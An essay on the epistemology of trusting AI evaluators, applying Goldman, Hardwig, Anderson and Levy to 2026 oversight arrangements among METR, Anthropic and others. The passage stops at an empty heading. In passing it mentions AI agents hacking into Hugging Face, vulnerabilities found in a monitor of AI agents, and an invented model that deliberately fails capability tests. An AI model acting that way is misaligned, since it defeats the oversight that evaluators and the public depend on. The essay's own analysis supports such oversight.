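# How non-experts can rationally trust those who evaluate advanced AI

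## Why people must rely on others to judge AI

Advanced AI systems are general-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, that write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Few people can tell from their own knowledge whether such a system is safe. The rest rely on someone who has looked into it, such as a testing organisation, a campaigner, the company that built the system (its developer), or another AI model. Philosophers have long worked on the general form of this problem. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) traces it to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

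In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 73% of American respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (reported in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Hardly any of them can have inspected a model, so their worry rests on what other people told them, and any reassurance would have to as well.

More openness from developers would only partly help. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, and that the details a company does publish often take an expert to interpret. A person who cannot judge a question from their own knowledge is a novice on that question, however intelligent or educated they are. A regulator with a law degree and a professor of chemistry are both novices about whether a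 model conceals its abilities.

### From the citizen to the model

On 30 September 2026 Chris Painter, the president of METR, gave the US Senate written testimony about an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. The testimony, which appears in METR's *Updates*, is an example of legislators, who are mostly novices themselves, relying on an evaluator. Citizens in turn rely on legislators and regulators, or on reporters who follow them.

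Evaluators also have to rely on other people. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's account of how its models might misbehave in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working solely from the company's internal version of the report. Reviewers in that position have to assume that the developer's staff described their tests accurately and left out nothing important. The staff, in turn, drew their conclusions from what the model did and wrote during testing.

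Evaluators can sometimes get more direct evidence about a model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw "chains of thought", the working that a model writes out before it answers. Such access makes evaluators less dependent on the developers' documents, but they still have to rely on what the model writes and does in tests. Its written working may be incomplete, and it may behave differently in use.

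An error anywhere in this chain reaches the citizen unless someone in between can catch it. METR's staff might notice that a developer has misread a test result, but a senator almost certainly would not.

### Evaluators, advocates and evaluator models

An intermediary is any person, organisation or AI model whose judgement about an AI system others rely on. METR is an evaluator, an outside organisation that tests AI systems or reviews developers' claims about them. In September 2026 it published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 before that model's release. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

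People often call this work auditing, though METR once said it had not meant to claim to have audited anything, or to provide meaningful oversight. An auditor checks claims against a stated standard and issues an opinion on them. Brundage and colleagues want this for AI. Under their definition of frontier AI auditing, outsiders with extensive, secure access to a developer's confidential information rigorously check whether what it says about safety and security is true, and whether its systems and practices meet the standards that apply to them. Such an audit needs claims precise enough to check and a standard to check them against.

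For the risk of losing control of AI, both are scarce. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' present claims are too general to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff writing in a personal capacity, would rather have outside groups investigate than audit. They would form hypotheses about what could go wrong, then look for evidence in whatever way works. To a novice, an auditor's clean opinion means that a company met a standard, and is worth as much as that standard, whereas an investigator's report means that certain people looked at certain things and found what they describe.

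Advocates argue for one side. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, answers the title question "No" and argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. An advocate has a motive to look for facts that embarrass the other side, including some that an evaluator on good terms with a developer might pass over. But a reader who knows which side an advocate is on can predict the conclusion in advance, so the conclusion by itself is poor evidence, and any value the piece has lies in the facts and reasons it supplies.

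The remaining kind of intermediary is an evaluator model, an AI that people use to judge another model's output or conduct, usually because there is too much of it for humans to read. In Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic built, one model holds conversations with the model under test, and a third model reads the transcripts and scores them for signs of bad behaviour. Anthropic later gave the tool to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs. An unsigned commentary, *Anthropic Hands Petri to Meridian Labs*, welcomed the move, arguing that any result about Claude was suspect while Anthropic owned the tool. The transfer addresses that worry, but someone would still have to establish separately whether the scoring model scores well.

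### The commitments of September and October 2026

In autumn 2026, Anthropic began to move evaluators inside the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in a September essay that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. In the passage that Gyges quotes, Amodei said these evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks, and committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals.

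The first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Anthropic said that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. It also acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report their findings. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work itself because there is no pooled or public fund.

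Eleven days later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page pact. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The Straits Times reported that the companies promised to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Neither account mentions embedding, so the other signatories appear to have promised much less than Anthropic had. The term "auditors" is also premature, because nobody has settled what standards they would audit against. Basu reports that the two best-known advocates in the dispute interpreted the accord in opposite ways. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, presented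 it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The company named Accenture and SecureBio as further evaluators and mentioned early talks with others, including Hugging Face. According to the reference page *SecureBio*, that biosecurity organisation had earlier helped Anthropic build tests of whether a model could design dangerous DNA fragments that evade screening at gene-synthesis companies. Anthropic said it could not publish all the relevant information because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so outsiders with deep access would examine it and report their reasoned conclusions.

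Press coverage of this announcement gave novices different impressions. The headline of Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) told French readers that the company would not be able to silence its six evaluators. The opening sentence of EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) said that Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Both are right, because Anthropic gave up its veto over the conclusions but kept some control over the evidence.

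Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the public an example of that combination. It opens with a notice that METR's staff could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. Whether or not that reason is good, readers of the assessment have to take more on trust than METR's staff did.

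### Trusting someone, and having good reason to

Goldman describes how philosophers disagree about whether a novice can have grounds for trusting an expert. John Hardwig held that laypeople who rely on experts do so blindly, although they may still gain knowledge that way. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley held instead that someone's assertion gives a hearer some initial reason to believe it, even if the hearer knows nothing about the speaker.

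Goldman doubts that this settles much in practice, because what a hearer learns about a speaker can outweigh any default entitlement to believe them. Suppose you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing vehicle. You have some reason to believe the descriptions, but you lose it if you open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded. The default also fails when two experts contradict each other, as experts on AI routinely do, because the hearer cannot be entitled to believe both. Trusting for good reason means having evidence that this particular source is likely to be right. A person without such evidence may still trust a reliable evaluator, but only by luck.

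The evidence has to support expertise, which Goldman defines by truth, not reputation. An expert in a domain holds more true beliefs and fewer false ones about it than the vast majority of people, and can use them to answer new questions. Goldman also sets a minimum threshold, so merely avoiding a few popular errors in a field where nearly everyone is wrong does not make someone an expert. Cotra calls the science of loss-of-control risk from AI "nascent", and means that as a generous description. On some questions, the best evaluator may know far more than the public and still know too little to meet Goldman's threshold. A novice therefore has to find out whether anyone knows enough to be an expert, as well as who knows most.

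People can also trust an evaluator's honesty without trusting its judgement. Cotra thinks outside scientists will generally have to trust that METR is not lying, but that METR should publish enough evidence that they need not trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. This works well for scientists who can follow the evidence, but novices cannot follow it, so they have to rely on the judgement of the evaluator or of the scientists who check its work.

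Novices can, however, check some of the statements in an expert debate. Goldman calls these statements exoteric, and calls those that novices cannot check esoteric. Gyges's complaint about staffing contains one of each. Anyone can count the technical staff METR lists on its website (there are 25), but whether 25 people are enough to find a dangerous flaw in a frontier model is esoteric. A statement's category can change as novices gain evidence. A forecast that a model will cause no serious incident within a year is esoteric when an evaluator makes it but largely exoteric a year later, provided that incidents come to light.

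### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that a system is safe, treating every system for simplicity as either safe or unsafe. An evaluator then examines the system and passes it. The regulator knows that this evaluator passes 95% of safe systems. To work out how much the pass should change the 80% estimate, the regulator also needs to know the false-pass rate, which is the chance that the evaluator passes a system that is unsafe.

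Suppose there are 1,000 such systems, of which 800 are safe and 200 unsafe, and the evaluator passes 760 of the safe ones. If it also passes 60% of the unsafe ones, 120 of the 880 systems it passes are unsafe, or about one in seven. If it passes only 10% of the unsafe ones, 20 of the 780 are unsafe, or about one in forty. The regulator's risk in relying on a pass therefore depends on how often the evaluator passes unsafe systems.

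The likelihood ratio puts this into a single figure. It is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same report if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio of a pass = P(pass | safe) ÷ P(pass | unsafe)

Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1. With a false-pass rate of 60%, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6, and the odds rise to about 6.3 to 1. With a false-pass rate of 10%, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.10, or 9.5, and the odds rise to 38 to 1.

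| False-pass rate | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance the system is safe after a pass | Chance the system is safe after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 86% | 33% |
| 30% | 3.2 | 93% | 22% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 97% | 18% |

The evaluator in the top row passes safe and unsafe systems equally often, so its report is no evidence of safety. The same is true of a paid advocate who would call the system safe whatever the facts. The ratio also measures the weight of a report separately from a person's initial opinion. A sceptic who starts out 50% confident that the system is safe ends at about 61% after a pass from the lax evaluator and 90% after a pass from the strict one. The sceptic and the regulator can agree on how much weight each report deserves and still disagree about how likely the system is to be safe.

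Getting better at recognising safe systems hardly helps. If the lax evaluator passed every safe system instead of 95% of them, the regulator's confidence that a passed system is safe would be 87% instead of 86%. That confidence depends almost entirely on the false-pass rate, which a novice can't observe directly. To measure it, someone would have to assemble systems known to be unsafe and count how many the evaluator had passed, but which systems are unsafe is the esoteric question the novice needed an evaluator to answer. The evaluator may not know its own rate either, since, as Cotra notes, there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Novices can observe cues, which are outward signs of reliability such as a track record or the absence of a financial tie. Goldman names five sources of such evidence and thinks they can sometimes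 be enough.

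## The view that outsiders can choose experts by indirect signs

Goldman devised his five sources of evidence for a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and cannot learn the subject before deciding which to believe. Scientists often judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's opinions with their own, which a novice cannot do.

A juror who did not see a crime is in a similar position when two eyewitnesses give conflicting accounts of it. The juror can find out whether each witness was there and how good each one's eyesight is. These facts are good grounds for believing one witness over the other, even though they do not reveal who committed the crime. Goldman thinks novices can find comparable facts about experts.

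In an invented case, a developer wants to release a new model, and two evaluators disagree about whether it can break into computer networks. Ashdown reports that it cannot, while Birch reports that it can but fails on purpose during tests. A legislator who has never tested a model has to decide which report to believe.

### Reasons to think that an expert has good reasons

Goldman accepts most of what Hardwig said about the novice's position. The novice usually lacks some or all of the expert's premises, cannot judge how well they support the conclusion, and does not know the objections to them. But Goldman thinks Hardwig gave too little attention to the possibility that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have other reasons to believe that the expert has good ones, or better ones than a rival expert has.

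Birch's R would include thousands of pages of test transcripts and a trained sense of what a deliberate failure looks like, and the legislator has neither. But if an outside laboratory repeated Birch's tests and got the same result, the legislator could understand that fact, and it would be a reason to think that Birch's evidence is sound.

Goldman draws a related distinction between two ways of learning from an argument. In direct justification, a hearer believes the conclusion because they have gained good grounds for the premises and for the step from them to the conclusion. In indirect justification, the hearer reasons from how the expert performs. Suppose Birch answers every objection that Ashdown raises, while Ashdown leaves Birch's objections unanswered. The legislator may infer that Birch knows more, since that would best explain the difference, and is therefore more likely to be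 right.

Either inference can fail. Ashdown may be silent because its contract forbids it to discuss the tests, rather than out of ignorance. The better expert can also be wrong. The strength of an inference to the best explanation depends on the hearer's reasons for ruling out the other explanations.

The view can be true even if these inferences are uncertain, as long as some cues favour the evaluator who is right and novices can recognise them. To reject it completely, a critic would have to hold that no such cues exist or that novices can never recognise them.

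Some real cases suggest otherwise. *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (Time, 2025) recounts how South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, decided in 1999 that pregnant women with HIV should not receive the drug AZT, citing a huge scientific literature on its dangers. Papers critical of the drug did exist, but the sociologist Harry Collins argues that anyone able to search a medical database could have seen, without knowing any virology, that most of them were out of date and that by 1999 they were extremely rare.

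### The five sources, applied to two reports

The table applies Goldman's five sources to Ashdown and Birch.

| Source | Ashdown: the model cannot break into networks | Birch: it can, and hides it | What the legislator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Ignores the objection that its tests gave the model too little time | Meets an objection to its scoring by rescoring 200 runs by hand and publishing the results | Some support for Birch |
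| Agreement from other experts | Three organisations endorse the report after reading its summary | One laboratory repeats the tests and gets the same result | Support for Birch, despite the numbers |
| Appraisal by experts on experts | Holds a certificate for record-keeping and data security | Has no certificate, but other testers use its published methods | Slight support for Birch |
| Interests and biases | Takes its fee from the developer | Takes money from a donor who campaigns for stricter regulation | A reason for caution about both |
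| Track record | Passed twelve earlier models, with no reported incidents | Warned about four earlier models, of which one later broke into a network and three never came out | Very little |

The three organisations that endorsed Ashdown's report would probably have endorsed a mistaken one too, since they saw only its summary. The laboratory that repeated Birch's tests could have got a different answer. Goldman considers track record potentially the best source of evidence, but there is too little of it here. Ashdown's record would look the same if some of the twelve models it passed had dangerous abilities that nobody had yet used.

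Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, point out that Goldman gives no details on how the legislator should combine these sources. On their reading, the basic idea is to believe whichever expert is unlikely to be biased and scores higher on the other four sources. That works when the sources agree, but it gives no guidance when, say, the expert with the better track record also has the worse conflict of interest.

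The legislator could weigh the two pieces of evidence using likelihood ratios. Suppose the legislator starts out undecided, and thinks the exchange of arguments is 1.5 times as likely if Birch is right as if Ashdown is, and the repeated result 3 times as likely. Multiplying these ratios gives odds of 4.5 to 1 for Birch, or about 82%. But multiplying is valid only if the two pieces of evidence do not share a flaw. If the laboratory borrowed Birch's scoring software, an error in the software would spoil both tests. The legislator might then lower the second ratio to 1.5, which reduces the probability to about 69%. All these ratios are guesses, so neither percentage deserves much confidence, but it is reasonable to lean towards Birch on either set of guesses.

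### What a credential is worth

Credentials are often the easiest of these signs to look up. Goldman counts degrees, professional accreditation and work experience as appraisals by other experts. He assumes that established authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and propositions those authorities consider fundamental. A certificate is therefore evidence that its holder agrees with the certifiers about the basics of their field, but it is evidence of expertise only if the certifiers are right about them.

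People with credentials may not be experts. Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, gives the example of the phrenologist Franz Gall, who was never an expert because nobody can competently judge personality from the shape of a skull. A college of phrenologists could still have set strict examinations, but its diplomas would have certified thorough knowledge of a false theory. Goldman makes a similar point about a current profession, citing Robyn Dawes's argument that the real expertise of mental health professionals is very much in doubt despite their many credentials.

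Credentials also go out of date because, according to Grundmann, certificates and awards mainly reflect past competence. He cites Peter Duesberg, who became famous as a virologist and later disputed that a virus causes AIDS. Even someone who is still competent may not have used that competence in a particular judgement, because of bias or a stake in the outcome. Peer-reviewed papers are also weaker evidence than they look, because reviewers often accept work they find important and well argued without agreeing with it.

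Time notes that credentials are little help when experts with similar ones disagree, as they often do. In January 2019, German television viewers watched two professors argue over whether nitrogen oxides from diesel cars were harmful below the legal limit. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, had published a paper dismissing the danger with 113 co-signatories, mostly medical doctors. His opponent, an epidemiologist, argued awkwardly and cited many studies. Grundmann points out that viewers could have learned from Wikipedia that the epidemiologist was researching the toxic effects of nitrogen oxides, while Köhler ran a hospital and had never researched them. Viewers could therefore have distinguished the two professors by their research experience.

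Non-experts who rely on certificates also need a reason to trust the bodies that issue them. The legislator cannot judge an accrediting body's expertise any better than Birch's, and if a second body vouches for the first, the legislator needs a reason to trust the second. Goldman and Grundmann both base trust in certificates on something other than more certificates. Goldman uses track records. Novices can sometimes see for themselves that a person keeps getting answers right, as when a mechanic repairs one car after another, and can then extend some trust to the people whom that person trains or recommends. Grundmann doubts that laypeople can check many track records, and would have them start from membership of the scientific community, as long as they have no sign that its members are breaking its rules.

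AI evaluation is too new to have much of that support. Accreditation on Goldman's model requires methods that the certifiers regard as fundamental, and research on loss-of-control risk does not yet have them. The people who might act as certifiers have also not had time to build a long record of judgements that later events confirmed.

An accrediting body could still check whether an evaluator protects confidential data, keeps complete records, discloses who pays it, and gets the same result when it repeats a measurement. These checks would exclude careless evaluators, but they would not reveal the false-pass rate, because a test that misses hidden abilities will miss them again when it is repeated. The body could estimate that rate by planting flaws in models, but planted flaws might be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

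For now, evaluators rely on credentials from older fields. A doctorate in biology is good evidence that its holder can recognise a dangerous DNA sequence, but very little evidence that they can tell whether a model is concealing its ability to design one.

### Anderson's criteria for citizens

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic than Goldman. She argues that a democracy can base its policies on science that most citizens cannot assess, provided citizens can judge which scientists to trust and whether those scientists agree. She thinks a high-school education and a web browser are enough to make these judgments.

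Her first criterion is expertise. She ranks people in eight steps, from laypersons, through scientists in other fields, to researchers who publish in the field, those whose findings other experts build on, and the field's leaders. The weight a person's word deserves rises most steeply over the last three steps. Her second criterion is honesty. Conflicts of interest, past fraud, selective use of data and misrepresenting opponents all call a person's honesty into question.

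The third criterion is responsiveness to criticism. Anderson imagines someone who denies evolution and insists that there are no transitional fossils. When a palaeontologist describes a series of them leading to modern whales, the denier repeats the claim, and anyone can see that this is no answer. Anderson accepts that her test would not have caught a denier who replied that two of the fossils were reptiles, which is false but has the form of a proper answer.

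The last criterion is consensus, which citizens can look for in literature reviews, surveys of experts and statements by scientific academies. Anderson tried her criteria on climate change, using only what a simple web search would turn up. She found a survey of climate papers in which 75% endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position, and none rejected it. She also found a petition against the consensus with a claimed 31,072 signatures, but only 3,697 of the signers claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. *Scientific American* randomly sampled 30 of the signers who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher.

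This shows that a careful layperson can use indirect signs to settle a question that a large, mature science has already settled. A new AI model is a much harder case. The legislator may have two reports to go on instead of hundreds of papers, and Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until a consensus forms. A citizen can do that, but the developer will release the model or hold it back whether or not the legislator has formed a view.

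Her criterion of responsiveness also needs adapting. She counts it against scientists if they bypass peer-reviewed journals or go to the press before making their case to other experts. Journal review often takes months, so an evaluator reporting on a model about to be released usually can't wait for it. The legislator could ask instead whether Ashdown and Birch published their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and whether they corrected errors others found.

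### Whether novices would use the signs well

Anderson concedes that many people who could apply her criteria do not. She cites an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate authors. When an author described global warming as a high risk, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values rated the author a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same authors described the risk as low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second rated them trustworthy experts. The credentials were the same, so participants evidently judged the experts partly by whether they liked the conclusion.

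Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo object that Goldman and those who followed him assume novices are competent and unbiased. They find some encouragement in a review of the evidence by Hugo Mercier, who concluded that people ordinarily judge a message by cues much like Goldman's, including the source's past performance and how many others agree. But people also systematically depart from these cues, often along cultural lines.

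The philosopher Johnny Brennan argued in 2020 that Anderson's criteria are much harder to use than she supposed, especially for people who already hold a mistaken opinion. These people need the criteria most, but they often lack the knowledge to apply them accurately, and their biases make them resist correction. Brennan proposes that novices examine their own reliability the way they examine an expert's. The legislator, for example, could ask whether Birch's campaigning donor would have seemed so easy to excuse if Birch had passed the model.

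Brennan called his optimism "reserved" from the start. In a reply on the website of the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, he agreed that two critics were right to temper it further. Self-examination may well correct a bias that the legislator can recognise, but it cannot supply missing knowledge. Levy (2024) objects in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that using the criteria as Goldman and Anderson intend would take genuine expertise.

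## The view that outsiders cannot, and must build on trust they already have

Levy's objection revives John Hardwig's claim, which Goldman had set out to answer, that a layperson's reliance on an expert is blind. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) starts with things he believes without evidence of his own, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because its carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

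### Hardwig on blind reliance

Hardwig thinks person B can rationally believe a claim if B has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe it, even if B could never understand A's evidence. If such beliefs were irrational, the more a society knew, the less rational its members would be, since each of them would hold more beliefs on someone else's word.

Goldman could accept all of this, but he and Hardwig disagree about where B's reasons come from. Hardwig thinks a layperson who asks the right questions will catch only the more obvious quacks. A patient can ask other doctors about a cardiologist, but their answers are also expert testimony, so the patient is just relying on more experts. In a later paper (1991), Hardwig called such trust blind. Goldman notes that Hardwig first wrote "at least partially blind" and then dropped the qualification.

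Hardwig nevertheless holds that people can gain knowledge this way. His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors about short-lived particles. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. One group then spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of the data. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig argues that if the result is known at all, either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows it although no single member does.

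Hardwig concludes from this that laypeople may raise objections but must let the experts decide whether the objections are any good. Laypeople may refuse to defer if they have reason to think that an expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is protecting colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument for themselves. If the best experts disagree, laypeople should suspend belief or admit that they are choosing on a nonrational basis. Hardwig offers no further guidance to the legislator who has to choose between Ashdown and Birch.

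Hardwig also denies that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are evidence for the expert's claim, because the case for the claim is no stronger once the layperson has heard about it. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, argues that these reasons do give the layperson evidence for the claim. His account fits the use of safety reports better, because a pass from a strict evaluator should raise a regulator's confidence even though it adds nothing to what the evaluator knows. His account does not explain how the regulator can recognise a strict evaluator, a problem Levy takes up.

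### Levy's argument

Levy accepts that Goldman's five sources are the right ones, that people already use them, and that people often gain knowledge this way. But he denies that the sources can also let someone show, as Goldman wants, that they trust well and their neighbour trusts badly.

Levy first argues that disputes tend to end when a cue is easy to read. In the disputes that last, the cues point both ways or someone has made them hard to read. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, lent his name to campaigns that cast doubt on established science, so both sides had excellent credentials. Climate sceptics who face questions about their funding reply that climate scientists need grants and want prestige. Levy does not think these pressures are equal, but he thinks it takes expertise to see why. Tobacco companies, for instance, paid for research into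 real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, and a layperson could not easily have seen how funding this research misled people.

Novices have the same difficulty with experts' track records. A customer whose new brake pads work well can tell that the mechanic knows how to fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a novice cannot judge economists and epidemiologists by how well they predicted the effects of lockdowns, because experts still disagree even about how many deaths the 2008 recession caused. One estimate attributes more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in rich countries to it, while other research finds that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. Agreement among experts is no easier to use, because a novice would have to know whether they reached their views independently enough.

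The legislator has similar trouble. Ashdown takes a developer's fee and Birch takes a campaigner's donation, and the legislator has to judge which of them is more likely to distort a test. It is also hard for the legislator to tell whether rescoring 200 runs by hand answers the objection to Birch's scoring. A specialist might be able to answer both questions.

Levy then argues that people who trust the wrong experts need not be careless or insincere. A Fox News viewer hears a climate sceptic described as holding a university post, and a *New York Times* reader sees a climate scientist described the same way. Neither checks the credentials, because both trust the outlet to have chosen someone suitable. Levy considers both responses rational. If the viewer did check, he would look for credentials from institutions he already trusted.

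Levy concludes that the criteria can extend trust from familiar sources to new ones but cannot justify that trust in the first place. People will generally reach reliable experts if they start by trusting reliable institutions, but not if they start with unreliable ones, however carefully they apply the criteria.

Bad choices of adviser may compound. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* describes fields in which only experts can recognise other experts. A field is a "cognitive island" if outsiders have no test of expertise in it and it has no links to a field where they have one. People with mistaken views about such a field choose advisers who share the mistakes, and the advice then makes their judgement worse. Nguyen thinks this can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

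His most likely examples are morality and aesthetics. Outsiders can check particle physics because nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can tell whether a bomb or a reactor works. High finance before the mortgage crash was an intermediate case, because its tests were so obscure that outsiders could hardly use them.

AI evaluation probably falls in between as well. People who watch a model break into a network can see that it is able to, even if they don't understand how, but if it fails, they cannot tell whether it was trying. Evaluators have little evidence about whether a model was trying that they can show a novice, and novices who choose an evaluator because its conclusions sound sensible may go wrong in the way Nguyen describes.

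### The comparison with experts outside their field

Levy supports his argument by comparing novices with experts who judge questions outside their own field. Philosophers, following Nathan Ballantyne, call this epistemic trespassing when the expert settles the question on their own assessment of the evidence. Someone who studies how viruses evolve, for example, typically lacks the competence to judge whether a lockdown does more good than harm. If we learn that a judgement came from a trespasser, we have a reason to distrust it. Levy argues that if trained and intelligent people become unreliable outside their field, novices who judge the same questions can hardly expect to do better.

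It can take expertise even to tell whether someone is judging matters outside their field. William Happer, who denies that humans are causing climate change, is a physicist. Climate science relies on physicists, so his training does not settle whether he is outside his field.

The comparison with trespassers is a useful warning about famous outsiders. If a distinguished cryptographer spent an afternoon with Birch's report and declared it sound, the legislator should not give that verdict much weight. But the comparison adds little independent support to the case against Goldman, because it depends on the earlier steps. A trespasser judges evidence about viruses or the climate, whereas Goldman's novice judges evidence about people. The novice makes the trespasser's mistake only if nobody can judge the people without judging the subject, which Levy's discussion of the cues was meant to establish.

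### When every expert has something to gain

Levy's novice struggles to tell whose interests are distorting the debate. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, considers situations in which every available expert may have interests that differ from the listener's. He calls them contexts of strategic expertise and gives four conditions:

- One side knows much less than the other, and both sides know it.
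- The gap comes from the other side's expertise.
- The expert's interests differ to some extent from the listener's.
- The difference gives the listener at least some reason not to trust the expert completely.

Patients and doctors meet these conditions, as do car owners and mechanics. The experts need not be deceiving anyone.

Guerrero complains that philosophers of testimony have mostly studied cases like a stranger giving directions, who has no motive to mislead. The default entitlement to believe people, which Burge and Foley defend, may suit such cases, but he thinks it lapses in strategic contexts. He also thinks that listeners in those contexts cannot gain knowledge from an expert's word alone, even if the expert knows the truth and tells it, because they could easily have met a misleading expert instead and not noticed the difference. This goes further than Hardwig, who allowed that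 blind reliance could yield knowledge. If Guerrero is right, someone who believes a true safety report merely because an evaluator issued it does not know that the system is safe.

Disclosure only partly helps. It can show that one expert has a larger stake than another, but people already know that a mechanic profits from repairs. Credentials may show that someone is an expert, but they reveal very little about whether that person is sincere.

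AI evaluation meets all four conditions. The public knows that it understands far less than evaluators do, and the gap comes from the evaluators' expertise. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and METR's staff depend on developers for access. Evaluators that take no money from developers may still want to please donors or attract attention. These pressures give the public some reason for reserve, which is all that Guerrero's definition requires, though they are not evidence that a particular evaluator has slanted a report.

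However, the definition is broad enough to cover most doctors, and people can have good reason to follow medical advice. Placing AI evaluation in this category shows that an evaluator's word is not enough by itself, but relying on evaluators can still be rational. It matters more whether the evaluators' interests all favor the same result. Ashdown's client wants a pass and Birch's donor would probably welcome a fail, so the legislator could learn a good deal if either evaluator reported the opposite of what its funder hoped for.

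### Which replies succeed

Levy concedes in a footnote that it arguably takes less expertise to choose between two answers than to work one out from scratch. The person choosing can build on whatever the rival experts agree about, including which questions are central. Suppose Ashdown and Birch agree that their dispute depends on whether the model does better when it has ten times as long for each task. The legislator can then ask whether anyone has run that test and what happened, without having to understand why the dispute depends on it.

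This is a good reply to the claim that judging between conflicting experts requires expertise. It also weakens the comparison with trespassing, because the legislator borrows a standard from the experts instead of inventing one. But it works only if the rival experts agree on what would settle the matter, and an expert who benefits from continued doubt has a motive never to agree.

Another reply is that non-experts can check some facts about experts. Goldman notes that novices can often find out who paid for a piece of research. He cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have sponsored work on the more promising drugs, so the gap is not an exact measure of bias. Still, someone who knows no oncology can reasonably be more cautious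 about a favourable report if a drug company sponsored it.

Levy could answer that the public can see the payment but not its effect on the findings. He is right about disputes in which both sides have something to gain. But Goldman claimed only that if a novice has good evidence of bias in one expert, none in the other, and nothing else to go on, the novice should prefer the second. Levy gives no strong reason to reject that.

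Predictions are a more serious problem for Levy. Goldman's example is an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, which anyone there will be able to check by looking up. People who see several such forecasts come true have a reason to trust astronomers even if they don't already trust a university or newspaper that vouches for them. So at least one of the criteria can justify new trust, and Levy's conclusion is too strong as a general claim.

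Levy's best answer is that where track records exist, people have usually already used them to settle disputes, so the remaining disputes lack them. That is plausible for a dispute as old as the one about climate change, but much less so for one that began last month, and disputes about AI models are often that new. But evaluators' track records are still short, so novices mostly cannot rely on them yet. Levy remarks that he can see when ChatGPT breaks down without understanding how it works, but a model that concealed an ability during a test would not fail so visibly.

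Neither reply refutes the claim that people with bad sources can apply the criteria in good faith and still go wrong. Lessons in spotting experts may therefore not help those who need them most. But if one person's trusted source has a long record of correct forecasts and another's has a record of failures, the first person has better grounds for trust, even if both are equally conscientious.

### Levy's proposal

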